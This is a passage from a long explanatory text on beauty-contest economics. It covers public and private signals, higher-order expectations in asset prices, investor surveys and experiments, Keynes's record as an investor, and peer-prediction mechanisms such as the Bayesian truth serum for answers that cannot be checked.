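Limited reasoning also protects people from the harm that Morris and Shin described. Cornand and Heinemann prove that if everyone stops at level 2 or below, a more precise public signal always reduces the average squared error. A level-2 player favours the shared news but does not expect others to do the same, so the players' reactions do not reinforce one another. Harm is possible from level 3 onwards, but it did not occur in simulations with the mix of strategies that Cornand and Heinemann had observed. When they removed the players whose weights fitted no level of reasoning, even a small share of equilibrium players was enough to cause harm in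 some cases where r was above 0.75 and the private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public signal.

These experiments used equally precise signals, but the harmful case requires an imprecise public signal. In *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015) varied the precision with 108 participants in Lyon, who played in groups of six. The private signal was always within 10 of the hidden number, while the public one was within 5, 10 or 20. Each player gave her best estimate of the number and then made a separate choice that also paid her for being close to the group. The table shows the predicted weight on the public signal and then the measured weight. The predictions differ from those of the formula above because the signal errors were spread evenly over their range instead of following a bell curve.

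| Public signal within | Best estimate | Group choice, r = 0.5 | Group choice, r = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 90% / 72% | 95% / 75% | 98% / 86% |
| 10 | 50% / 51% | 67% / 66% | 87% / 75% |
| 20 | 10% / 36% | 17% / 48% | 41% / 61% |

Players gave too little weight to a precise public signal and far too much to a poor one. Most of this error already appeared in their best estimates, when they earned nothing for agreeing. The reward for agreement then pushed them further towards the public signal. With the poorest public signal and r = 0.5, they gave it nearly three times the equilibrium weight, which was already higher than the signal's accuracy warranted. Baeriswyl and Cornand conclude that it may be better not to publish inaccurate information.

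The rules of the experiment may exaggerate this a little. Players had to choose a point between their two signals, so careless choices would move the average weight towards the middle, raising it where it should be 10% and lowering it where it should be 90%. But Baeriswyl and Cornand found that players often chose the ends of the range, so reluctance to pick extremes cannot be the whole explanation.

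People may also neglect private evidence before they weigh it. In *Double overreaction in beauty contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2021), players choose how closely to follow public announcements. In equilibrium, wanting to agree makes them follow the announcements more closely and so give them more weight.

### Panels that reward agreement

Suppose the mine's owner hires ten of the engineers, pays them half for accuracy and half for closeness to the others, and averages their estimates. The derivation still works for a small panel if each member's pay depends on her distance from the other members' average. But the owner cares about the error of the average, and Morris and Shin show that this calls for quite different weights. Ten independent drilling errors largely cancel out, while the survey's error is the same in every estimate. If n engineers each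 put weight k on their own drilling, the average squared error of the panel's figure is:

k²/(nβ) + (1 − k)²/α

The panel's squared error is smallest when each engineer puts a weight of k = nβ/(α + nβ) on her own drilling. With ten engineers and equally precise signals, that weight is 91% and the error is 0.09. With r = 1/2, each engineer puts only 33% on her own drilling, and the error is 0.46. Without the survey, the error would have been 0.10.

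Some of this damage would remain without the reward for agreement. If the owner paid only for accuracy, each engineer would report her best estimate, with a weight of 50% on the survey, and the panel's error would still be 0.28 because the ten estimates would count the same survey ten times. To get the benefit of all ten test holes, the owner should ask for the result from each one and then add the survey once.

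In principle, the owner can also work backwards. If he knows that an engineer puts 2/3 of the weight on a survey figure of 60, he can infer from her estimate of 53.3 that her drilling suggested 40. So a moderate reward for agreement distorts the estimates without destroying the information in them. In practice, he has to guess the weights, which varied widely between people in the Strasbourg experiment. He also needs exact figures. At r = 0.99, a difference of 20 between two test holes changes the estimates by only 0.2, which rounding to whole numbers would usually hide. A yes-or-no question loses even more information. If he asked whether the mine holds over 52, and counted each estimate above that as a yes, he couldn't distinguish an engineer who believed 50 but named 53.3 from one who believed 60.

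The reward also affects how hard the engineers work. Morris and Shin point out that people have less reason to gather private information if they will barely use it. An engineer who expects to follow the survey may not bother to drill.

Keeping the survey secret until the estimates are in would help. If α is zero, the formula gives a_i = x_i for any r below 1, so each engineer reports what her drilling showed. Hiding a running tally of the panel's answers would help for the same reason, since the tally would serve as a public signal. But the engineers may share a textbook, a rumour or a first impression of the site, which the owner cannot take away. Secrecy also makes agreement harder. At r = 1 in Strasbourg, pairs who saw only a shared signal earned an average of 92 points out of 100, while pairs who saw only private signals earned 10.

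The owner could instead lower r by paying more for accuracy, but only if somebody eventually digs up the ore and measures it. If nobody will ever know how much there was, he can pay only for agreement. Then r is 1, and the engineers can all name the survey's figure without looking at their test holes.

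## Stock prices and what traders expect of other traders, from 2003

If a shareholder plans to sell next month, her profit depends on what other people will pay then. This can affect her much as a reward for agreeing with other shareholders would, even though nobody offers one. In *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (2006), which had circulated since 2003, Allen, Morris and Shin worked out how this could happen among perfectly rational traders. Economists often quoted Keynes's contest, but the standard models of share prices did not include it.

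### Why one investor is not enough

Many of those models treat the market as a single "representative" investor, whose beliefs set the price. Suppose she thinks a share is worth 110 today. She can't expect to think tomorrow that it is worth 115, because she would then have a reason to raise her estimate now. News may change her estimate, but she can't predict in which direction. The estimate she expects to have tomorrow is therefore the same as her estimate today.

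The law of iterated expectations lets economists replace a long chain of resales with one forecast of what the share will finally pay, so they don't have to model what traders believe about other traders' beliefs.

The law holds for each person's opinion, but it can fail for the average opinion of people who know different things. An investor who cannot predict how her own opinion will change can still predict that the average opinion of others will differ from hers, because they haven't seen her evidence.

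### Averages of averages

Suppose a share will pay θ, and investors have the same kinds of evidence as the engineers had about the mine. Everyone sees a public forecast y with precision α, and each investor i has a private signal with precision β. In a large crowd, the average estimate is:

Ē(θ) = (1 − w)y + wθ, where w = β/(α + β)

Now ask each investor to forecast this average. She knows y but not θ, so she puts her own estimate in place of θ:

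E_i[Ē(θ)] = (1 − w)y + wE_i(θ)

Averaging these forecasts over all the investors turns E_i(θ) into Ē(θ), which already contains θ with weight w. The result is:

Ē[Ē(θ)] = (1 − w²)y + w²θ

Each further round multiplies the weight on the true value by β/(α + β), so after k rounds that weight is [β/(α + β)]^k and the rest is on the public forecast.

Suppose the two signals are equally precise, the public forecast is 100 and the true value is 120. Then w is 1/2. The average estimate is 110, the average expectation of that average is 105, and the next round gives 102.5. After ten rounds the figure is 100.02, and the investors' private knowledge has almost no influence. If the true value were 80, the first three figures would be 90, 95 and 97.5. So the process pulls the result towards the public forecast, whether that forecast is too low or too high.

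Allen and colleagues cite a 1998 proof by Samet that if people start from the same prior beliefs, repeated averaging of their expectations always ends at the expectation based on public information alone, even if errors are not bell-shaped. With some distributions, though, a single round of averaging can move away from it.

Now suppose the share trades on three dates before it pays out, nobody learns anything new between those dates, and each price equals the average forecast of the next price.

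| Date | Price | Average estimate of the share's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 102.5 | 110 |
| 2 | 105 | 110 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 |
| Payout | 120 | |

The price climbs although no news arrives. The average buyer at date 1 doesn't foresee this. She thinks the share is worth 110, so she expects a price of 102.5 at date 2, which is exactly what she pays. She would expect to make 7.5 if she could hold the share until the payout, but she expects no gain if she has to sell at date 2.

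### The trading model

This example leaves out what traders could learn from the price. Anyone who understood the pattern could work back from the price of 102.5 to a true value of 120. Allen and colleagues therefore built a fuller model in which traders do learn from prices.

In this model, a share pays θ at date T + 1 and trades at dates 1 to T. Each generation of traders buys at one date, sells at the next and leaves the market. The traders dislike risk. Each knows the public forecast, every price so far and her own private signal, but not the private signals of earlier traders.

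The number of shares on offer also varies at random, perhaps because some outsiders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value. This noise prevents traders from working out everyone's private information from the price, because a low price may mean bad news or just a lot of sellers.

At the last trading date, a trader buys more shares the further her estimate lies above the price, and fewer the more uncertain she is:

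demand = τ[E_i(θ) − p_T] / Var_T(θ)

Here τ is her tolerance for risk and Var_T(θ) is the variance that remains in her estimate. The price has to make total demand equal the supply, s_T, so:

p_T = Ē_T(θ) − s_T Var_T(θ)/τ

A trader one date earlier cares about p_T, not θ, because she will sell at p_T. Working back date by date gives:

p_t = Ē_t Ē_{t+1} … Ē_T(θ) − s_t Var_t(p_{t+1})/τ

The last term averages to zero because supply is as likely to be above normal as below. That leaves today's average expectation of tomorrow's average expectation, and so on, ending with the average expectation of the payout.

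Allen and colleagues prove that at every trading date before the last, the price is on average further from the true value than traders' average estimate is. The price drifts and reaches the average estimate only at the last date.

The public forecast has less influence when traders also learn from prices. Traders who tolerate risk well, or who have very precise signals, trade heavily on what they know, which makes the price more informative. In the extreme case, the price reveals the true value. At the opposite extreme, very cautious traders barely act on their signals, so they learn nothing from the price, and the average path is the one in the table. Most markets presumably lie between these extremes.

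So public news can have too much influence on prices without anyone being foolish or wanting to conform. Allen and colleagues suggest that optimistic public information could keep a price high even when many traders have private evidence against it. They admit that their model does not produce the rapid rise and sudden crash that people usually call a bubble.

### Can informed traders correct the price?

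If investors think a share is worth 110 and it costs 102.5, they should buy it until the price reaches 110. The efficient market hypothesis holds that such trading keeps prices close to the best available estimate of value. In his Chicago Booth essay, Thaler recalls that the financial economist Michael Jensen wrote in 1978 that no other proposition in economics had more solid evidence behind it. Thaler thinks later events have weakened this claim, citing the crash of 1987, the technology shares of the late 1990s and the American housing boom that peaked in 2006. These episodes suggest that he is right, but a large fall in a price does not prove that the earlier price ignored what people knew at the time.

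Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for whatever stops informed traders from correcting a price. One limit is the risk that the estimate of 110 is wrong, or that random selling pushes the price down before the payout. Cautious traders therefore limit how many shares they buy, and in the model their combined purchases do not close the gap.

A short horizon is another limit. Allen and colleagues cite Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, who argued in 1992 that traders will not act on private information unless they expect the price to reflect it before they sell.

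Traders may also have to wait for one another. In a 2003 model by Abreu and Brunnermeier, traders notice at different times that a share is overpriced, and no single trader can bring the price down alone. A trader who has noticed doesn't know how many others have. She may do better to keep the share and try to sell just before the rest, so the overpricing continues for now even though she knows about it.

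Patient traders weaken the effect considerably. Allen and colleagues also solved a version with two trading dates in which the same people stay in the market until the payout. When supply is very noisy, the average price in the example is 110 at both dates. With short-lived traders, it would be 105 at the first date and 110 at the second. The average price is below 120 in both versions, but with patient traders this is only because people sensibly give the public forecast half the weight in their estimates.

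The result depends on some traders, though not necessarily all, selling before the payout. If each trader has some chance of needing her money early, the price lies between the patient and impatient cases. Keynes's point that borrowers and employees often cannot wait is a good reason to expect some impatience in any real market, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

### Dividends

Most shares pay dividends for many years, which should tie their prices to something real. Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2008), in *Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing*, extended the analysis to a share that pays dividends for ever, again with investors who each hold it for one period. Leaving aside risk, they show that the price is:

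P_t = Ē_t(D_{t+1})/R + Ē_t Ē_{t+1}(D_{t+2})/R² + Ē_t Ē_{t+1} Ē_{t+2}(D_{t+3})/R³ + …

D is the dividend and R is 1 plus the interest rate. Today's buyer will collect the next dividend herself, so the price includes an ordinary forecast of it. The dividend after that goes to the next owner, so today's buyer has to forecast what the market will expect it to be.

Suppose the public forecast of every annual dividend is 10, the truth is 12, the public and private signals are equally precise, and nobody learns anything more. The average investor expects 11 a year. Before discounting, the price includes 11 for the first dividend, but only 10.5 for the second and 10.25 for the third. The price therefore reflects investors' own forecasts closely for near dividends but much less closely for distant ones, which account for much of a growing company's value. Longer holding periods would bring the price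 closer to those forecasts, because an investor who holds for ten years instead of one collects ten dividends herself.

Bacchetta and van Wincoop use the term "higher order wedge" for the difference between the actual price and the price based on ordinary average forecasts. In their numerical examples it can be large. It is largest when private signals are of middling quality, presumably because investors wouldn't disagree if the signals were useless or perfect. The wedge also disappears in some markets where investors know different amounts, such as those where the better-informed know everything the others know.

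When investors reason correctly about one another, the wedge makes prices less volatile, because prices respond less to news about future dividends. For Keynes's contest to produce violent price swings, some investors probably have to be wrong about the others.

### What investors believe about other investors

Investors often think that other investors are wrong. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan studied this in *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* (2024; published in a finance journal in 2025), using surveys that the economist Robert Shiller began and Yale has continued. Each month the surveyors write to 500 wealthy individuals and 500 institutional investors in the United States. From July 2001 to April 2023 they received 6,688 replies from individuals and 5,591 from institutions.

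| Opinion | Individuals | Institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many people are too optimistic about shares | 59% | 52% |
| Many people are too pessimistic about shares | 62% | 62% |
| Shares will eventually fall a lot, but hold plenty for now | 35% | 33% |
| Shares will eventually rise a lot, but hold fewer for now | 35% | 32% |
| Shares cost more than they are really worth | 37% | 30% |
| Shares cost less than they are really worth | 11% | 19% |

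Few people agreed with both statements about what to hold for now, so about six in ten advised a position that went against their own long-term forecast. Keynes described this behaviour, and it was common throughout two decades, not only during famous bubbles.

The answers about optimism and pessimism are harder to interpret. The survey asked whether many people were showing great optimism and whether the respondent "must be careful not to be influenced by them". Many respondents agreed with this and with the matching statement about pessimism. But those who saw too much optimism were more likely to say that shares were overpriced, so they probably meant that others were mistaken.

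Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan combined the two answers into an index, from −2 to 2, of how optimistic respondents thought other people were. In months when the average index was one point higher, respondents expected returns to be 1.6 percentage points higher over the next month but 2.1 points lower over the next year. Respondents seemed to expect an overpriced market to rise further before it fell.

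Among people who replied in the same month, however, those who thought others more optimistic expected lower returns over the year, while their forecasts for the next month hardly differed. So the monthly pattern may not arise because seeing optimism in others makes a person expect a quick gain. Good economic news could raise both the optimism people see in others and their own forecasts for the next month. When leading economic indicators improved by one standard deviation more than expected, respondents raised their forecasts for the next month by about half a percentage point, lowered those for the year by slightly more, and became more likely to call other people too optimistic.

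It is also unclear how closely these beliefs match investors' trades. Over 69 quarters, respondents' one-month forecasts explained 24% of the variation in fund managers' and other investors' holdings of Dow Jones index futures, while their twelve-month forecasts explained almost none. This suggests that investors trade on their short-run expectations. But for S&P 500 futures, the figures were much closer, at 16% and 13%. The researchers could not match individual respondents to their own trades.

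If investors traded on their one-month forecasts, they generally did worse than they would have by holding cash. A strategy that bought or sold the market in proportion to the average forecast had a Sharpe ratio (average return above that of cash, divided by volatility) of −0.29.

These beliefs do not fit the model of Allen and colleagues well. In that model, when public news is too favourable, the price starts too high and on average drifts down from the beginning, whereas the survey respondents expected it to rise further first. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan explain this with the level-k model from the guessing game. Their speculators believe that others overreact to good news. When the price turns out less inflated than they expected, they conclude that the others haven't fully absorbed the news yet, and buy. The actual reason is that the market already contains speculators like themselves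 and traders who anticipate their reasoning. In this model, higher-order beliefs amplify price swings, but the mispricing shrinks and eventually vanishes as speculators reason further ahead.

### An experiment with real portfolios

Gorodnichenko and Yin (2024), in *Higher-Order Beliefs and Risky Asset Holdings*, tried to change people's beliefs about other investors, because a survey alone cannot easily show whether those beliefs cause people to buy shares. In November 2023 they asked 3,372 employed Americans who owned shares what return they expected from the S&P 500 over a year and what they thought other investors expected. The average answers were close, 3.4% and 3.8%, but a person's two answers often differed, with a correlation of 0.51.

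The researchers then told one randomly chosen group that company earnings had grown by about 2% over the past year, compared with the usual 7.5%. They told another group that other participants expected a return of 3.21%, and gave a control group no information. The researchers expected the earnings figure to affect mainly people's own forecasts, and the other participants' forecast to affect mainly beliefs about others. Because the two messages changed the two kinds of belief by different amounts, the researchers could estimate the effect of each kind of belief separately. In February 2024, a total of 2,151 people reported how they had divided their money.

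People held more stock when they became more optimistic themselves, but less when they came to think that others were more optimistic. With a person's own forecast held constant, a 10% increase in the return they thought others expected reduced the share of their portfolio in risky assets by 14.2 percentage points.

This contradicts a simple version of the beauty contest, in which people buy whatever they think others like. Shares, unlike faces in a newspaper, have prices. If others are already enthusiastic about a share, its price is probably high, and a buyer gains only if they become more enthusiastic before she sells. Keynes's professionals try to get ahead of the market, but most participants in this experiment didn't think they could. On average, they estimated that they took 15.5 days to react to important news and that other investors took 8.7. Only 22.5% thought they were faster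 than others. The negative effect was larger among those who thought they were slower, although the researchers are cautious about this comparison because the groups were small.

In another question, participants imagined that the S&P 500 had risen by 20% in three months. On average, they said they would put 19% more into shares and thought others would put in 28% more. If the others did nothing, they said they would still put in 16% more. Most of their stated response to a rising market therefore did not depend on what others would do next.

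The participants were private investors, aged 37 on average, who reported their own holdings. A hedge fund that expects to trade before the crowd might well respond the opposite way, and Gorodnichenko and Yin's theory predicts that it would.

### Prices and laboratory markets

Price data give the theory some support. Allen and colleagues note that share prices tend to keep moving in the same direction over periods of about one to twelve months, as they would if they drifted towards the true value. But slow or inattentive investors could produce the same pattern, and prices alone do not show what traders believed about each other. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan cite a 2009 argument by Banerjee, Kaniel and Kremer that the drift may disappear if traders learn from prices.

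Keynes had heard that ice companies' shares cost more in summer, and Thaler writes that recent studies still find this kind of seasonal pattern. The pattern suggests that investors give too much weight to current profits, but it doesn't suggest that they do so because they expect other investors to.

In a laboratory, experimenters can fix a share's true value and tell everyone what it is. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported on 22 such markets in 1988. Traders knew the odds of each dividend and how many trading periods remained, so they could calculate what a share was worth on average. In 14 of them, the price still formed a bubble and then crashed. Bubbles were less common among experienced traders but did not disappear.

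Some of these traders may have misunderstood the task. In 2014, Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan separated this confusion from doubts about whether other traders understood. They trained traders to understand how a share's value declines as the dividends run out, and varied whether the traders knew that everyone else had received the same training. Mispricing was lower when traders knew this than when they had only been trained themselves. So even people who understand what a share is worth may pay the wrong price if they aren't sure that others understand it too.

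### Keynes as an investor

Keynes tried both ways of investing he described. He ran a portfolio for King's College, Cambridge, from 1921 until his death in 1946, and its records survive. In *Keynes, King's, and Endowment Asset Management*, Chambers, Dimson and Foo (2014) estimate that the part he could invest freely earned 16.0% a year, compared with 10.4% for British shares in general. Over 25 years, £100 would grow to about £4,100 at the first rate and £1,200 at the second.

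In the 1920s Keynes tried to move between shares, bonds and cash ahead of the business cycle, and he failed to foresee the crash of 1929. In the CFA Institute's *How Did Keynes Perform as an Investor?*, David Chambers says that Keynes roughly matched the market in his first decade and was well behind it for three years in the late 1920s. By 1934 he was instead putting large sums into a few companies he thought he understood and holding them for years. In 1938 he wrote that most people who try to time the market "sell too late and buy too late, and do both too often".

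His trading records show the change. *Keynes the Stock Market Investor*, an earlier paper by Chambers and Dimson (2012), examined 1,019 of his purchases and sales of British shares. The shares he bought until the early 1930s did 5.3% worse than the market over the following year, and those he bought later did 5.4% better. He also traded less over time, with annual turnover averaging 55% of the share portfolio in the 1920s, 30% in the 1930s and 14% in the 1940s.

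Keynes had already given up trying to predict the market when he published the beauty contest passage in 1936, in a chapter where he called long-term investing scarcely practicable. But his own circumstances were unusual, because his college had no need to sell in a hurry and its fellows let him invest as he liked. At the National Mutual, an insurance company he chaired, other directors often challenged his investment decisions, and he resigned in 1938 after repeated disagreements. This fits his complaint that committees have little patience with an eccentric investor.

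Keynes's record alone cannot show that patience usually pays, especially since people study it partly because he was famous. Some of his gains also came from favouring smaller companies and shares with high dividends. High-dividend British shares beat low-dividend ones by 1.8% a year in this period, so a less gifted investor could have made part of the same profit. Cristiano and Marcuzzo (2018), in *John Maynard Keynes*, report that recent research has found his performance superior, but less stellar than people used to believe.

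Keynes's profits also don't show that patient investors keep prices right. Someone who buys at 102.5 and waits for the payout makes money because other traders have left the price too low. The portfolio he controlled at King's was worth £820,000 when he died, far too little to correct prices on the London stock market.

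## Paying people whose answers cannot be checked, from 2004

Keynes earned dividends when he was right about a company, but a website that wants to pay a restaurant reviewer for her honest opinion has no similar way to reward her. It can't see what she thought of the meal, and it has no correct answer to compare her review with. People who label photographs, mark essays or judge whether a comment is offensive are often in the same position, because checking their answers would cost more than the answers are worth.

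A flat fee gives the reviewer no reason to lie, but no reason to pay attention either. She may also have her own reasons to misreport. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, mention raters who prefer to be nice, fear retaliation or are friends of the restaurant's owner. In a field experiment in India, *Paying for the Truth*, farmers reported on their neighbours after hearing that the reports would help determine who won cash prizes. An organiser who wants to reward honesty in such cases can compare an answer only with other people's answers.

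### Payment for agreement

The simplest method is to pay two people when their answers match, which computer scientists call output agreement. In the ESP Game of 2004, two players saw the same picture and scored points whenever both typed the same word. The game's players produced labels for more than 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, asked what kind of knowledge such a game collects. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because her partner may not know the species.

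Waggoner and Chen proved that there is always an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that follows from their common knowledge. If both can recognise a dog but only one can recognise a dachshund, they answer "dog". In the earlier example with two possible populations, the only common knowledge was that the odds were three to one in favour of the population where 80% like A, so the common-knowledge answer is A, which everyone named when the prize was for matching.

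They also proved that, unless the organiser assumes something about what people know, every payment rule will leave some group whose members have no positive reason to reveal more than their common knowledge.

Uninformative equilibria are also almost impossible to avoid. If all the players ignore what they have seen, they are left with an ordinary game of choosing reports, and such games nearly always have a Nash equilibrium. When the others play that equilibrium, their reports don't depend on what they saw, so a player can't earn more by using what she saw.

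Predicting what a partner will say can lead people away from an answer they both know to be right. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, the true answer is X 40% of the time and Y 60% of the time. The first player always knows the answer. The second is certain of Y in 25% of cases and otherwise thinks X slightly more likely, so his honest answer in those other cases is X. When the first player sees that the answer is Y, she calculates a 58% chance that her partner is uncertain and will say X, so she says X to match him. She therefore says X every time, and he should do the same to match her. They then give the wrong answer 60% of the time, including the 25% of cases in which both know the answer is Y.

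*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies paying people for agreeing when their evidence comes in degrees but their reports do not, as when a marker can only pass or fail an essay. Suppose markers' impressions average 60 and the pass mark is 50. Each marker's best guess of a colleague's impression of the same essay is halfway between her own and 60, and the guess is equally likely to be too high or too low. If her own impression is 45, she guesses that the colleague's is 52.5, so she passes the essay in order to agree. By the same reasoning, she should pass anything above 40. If her colleagues also pass anything above 40, she should pass anything above 20, and one more step leads her to pass every essay.

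### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues describe an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller with an excellent record. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so paying her for agreeing with that buyer would discourage her from complaining. Their remedy, published in 2005, is peer prediction. The organiser converts her report into a forecast of someone else's report and pays her according to how accurate the forecast is.

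In the two-population example, a person who likes B should think there is a 60% chance that another person likes A, and a person who likes A should think the chance is 74.3%. The organiser can calculate these figures himself. If a player reports B, he credits her with a forecast of 60% for A and 40% for B. He then looks at another player's report and gives her this score:

score = ln(the probability her forecast gave to the other player's report)

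The logarithmic scoring rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. This score is zero or negative, and it is lowest for outcomes she said were unlikely. The rule is proper, meaning that she gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities she actually believes.

| Her report | Score if the other player reports A | Score if the other player reports B |
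| --- | --- | --- |
| A | ln 0.743 = −0.297 | ln 0.257 = −1.358 |
| B | ln 0.600 = −0.511 | ln 0.400 = −0.916 |

If the others are honest, a player who likes B expects:

Reporting B: 0.6 × (−0.511) + 0.4 × (−0.916) = −0.673

Reporting A: 0.6 × (−0.297) + 0.4 × (−1.358) = −0.722

So she does better by answering honestly, even though she still thinks the other player will probably say A. Under the matching prize, she did better by saying A if she thought the other player was more than 50% likely to say it. Under the logarithmic score, the threshold is 67%. Her estimate is 60% and an A-lover's is 74%, so both report their true preference.

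The organiser can add a fixed sum to every score so that nobody has to pay him, and multiply the scores to make effort worthwhile. But the advantage of honesty in this example is only 0.049 points, or 49p at £10 a point. The organiser would need to pay about £100 a point to outweigh a £5 bribe for saying A. The pay of someone who says A would then vary by more than £100 depending on what one other person reported.

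The organiser also has to know the right starting odds, and the players have to agree with him. If a player who likes B believes the starting odds were nine to one, not three to one, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the other player likes A, and reports A. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the odds from past ratings, and letting people who disagree state their own odds before they try the product.

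A player may know something else that helps her predict the other player's report. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who has a fair idea of what the computer scientists will think. If the organiser scores her against a computer scientist, she may shift her report towards his likely opinion. Asking her for a separate rating from each discipline's point of view would help, but an organiser cannot always list everything a reviewer might know.

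Even if all these conditions hold, everyone saying A is an equilibrium. Each player then scores −0.297, and would score −0.511 by switching to B. Honest players average about −0.60, so the group scores higher when everyone ignores their own tastes. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that the honest equilibrium is typically not the one that pays best.

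Miller and colleagues knew that raters could collude. They proposed funding each rater's payment from the payments of others, so that the group as a whole could not gain, and waiting until the reports were in to choose whom to compare each rater with. These measures remove the financial reward for colluding, but raters might still all say A to save themselves the trouble of trying the product.

### The Bayesian truth serum

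In 2004 Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a rule for organisers who don't know the odds. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts how the others will answer, much as Pathé had planned to collect votes and forecasts separately in 1920. The Bayesian truth serum, as Prelec called it, gives her one score for the accuracy of her prediction and another for her answer:

answer score = ln(share of people who gave that answer / average predicted share)

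The average here is geometric. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, so even an unpopular one can score well.

In the two-population example, people who like B predict that 40% of others do, while people who like A predict only 26%. Someone who likes B therefore expects 40% of the others to like B, but expects their average prediction to be too low, at about 31%. If the crowd is large and everyone else is honest, the scores are as follows.

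| Answer | Score if 80% like A | Score if 40% like A | What a person who likes B expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.12 | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| B | −0.34 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

She thinks the two populations are equally likely, so she expects to do better with B. The same calculation gives a person who likes A a reason to say A.

Respondents must still assume the same odds, though the organiser no longer needs to know them. The original rule also needs enough respondents that no one person can noticeably change the averages, but other researchers published versions for small groups from 2012. Respondents also have to trust the organiser, since few will check the mathematics.

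Everyone can still answer A and predict that everyone will answer A. The answer is then exactly as common as people predicted, so it scores zero. If the organiser gives equal weight to answers and predictions, the group's scores add up to zero whatever people say, so agreeing on A neither raises nor lowers their total pay.

### The surprisingly popular answer

An organiser can also use the predictions to choose between the answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed picking whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

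In the population where 60% like B, the 40% who like A predict about 26% for B, and the 60% who like B predict 40%. The average prediction is about 34%, far below 60%, so the rule picks B. In the other population, people predict about 71% for A, but 80% like it, so the rule picks A. An honest majority vote would have given the same results. The predictions are more useful when most people are honestly wrong.

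Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because Philadelphia is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. Most of those who said no knew about Harrisburg and knew that many others would get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people say yes when the statement is false and 90% would say yes if it were true. Respondents who know these figures, but aren't sure whether the statement is true, predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual figure is 60%, so yes is less popular than predicted and no is the surprisingly popular answer.

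Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because those who said yes were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideal respondents. They constructed two questions that produce the same votes and confidence levels but have opposite correct answers.

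They tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of twentieth-century artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the 290 items where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

Most people assumed that an unfamiliar artwork was probably cheap. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Because the professionals also predicted few high votes, the new rule classified a work as expensive if only about 25% of them voted that it was.

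The improvement was smaller on general knowledge, at 14%. For most of those questions, people predicted that the others would split fairly evenly, and predictions close to 50% rarely overturn a majority. The rule also depends on somebody having good evidence. Riley (2015) shows in *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* that in some circumstances no rule of this kind can be more accurate than the majority.

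The respondents in these tests had no stake in which answer the rule chose. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the rule assumes people do not act strategically. Someone who wants B to win can vote for B and predict that hardly anyone else will, which makes B's support look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest using truth serum payments on controversial questions to discourage this. The payments would have to be worth more to respondents than the outcome, which may be hard to arrange if the question is who receives a grant.

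### Many tasks at once

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule for paying people who do many similar tasks, such as labelling photographs. It rewards two people for agreeing on a task they share, and subtracts the rate at which their answers agree on unrelated tasks. If both give the same answer to every task, the reward and the subtraction cancel, so they earn nothing.

In the two-population example, suppose people are judging a long list of films, and A now means "I liked it" and B means "I didn't". Three-quarters of the films are each liked by 80% of viewers, and the rest by only 40%, so viewers like 70% of what they see overall. A viewer who disliked a film thinks there is a 40% chance that another viewer disliked it too, but only a 30% chance that the other viewer disliked an unrelated film.

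Reporting B: 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

Reporting A: 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1

So she should report B. Someone who liked the film expects about 0.04 from saying so and −0.04 from denying it. The organiser can estimate the odds from the answers, and he doesn't have to ask for predictions.

The next table compares what a group in the example earns on average when everyone is honest and when everyone says A. The units differ from row to row. The truth serum figures weight the answer and prediction scores equally.

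| Rule | Everyone honest | Everyone says A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching one other person | 0.64 | 1 |
| Peer prediction with the logarithmic score | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0 | 0 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.06 | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is the only one that pays people more for answering honestly than for always giving the same answer. It can't be used for a single decision, such as who should win an election, because there are no similar tasks from which to estimate the usual rate of agreement. It also assumes that the tasks are alike and that people use the same method on all of them. The original version covers only questions with two possible answers, but Victor Shnayder and co-authors extended it in 2016 to questions with more.

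### Agreement on cheap cues

Subtracting the usual rate of agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but people can still agree on something that varies from task to task and has little to do with the question. Suppose half the essays in a pile are good, and a marker who reads carefully judges each one correctly 80% of the time. Two careful markers agree on the same essay 68% of the time and on unrelated essays 50% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.18. Now suppose half the essays are over two pages long, and both markers pass only the long ones, without reading any of them. They always agree on the same essay and agree on unrelated essays half the time, so they earn 0.5, as much as two infallible markers would.

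Peer prediction and the truth serum have the same weakness, because they also reward an answer for its relation to other people's answers. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, cite work showing that such rules can fail when people choose what information to acquire. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several rules on three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX, and included coordination on signals of this kind.

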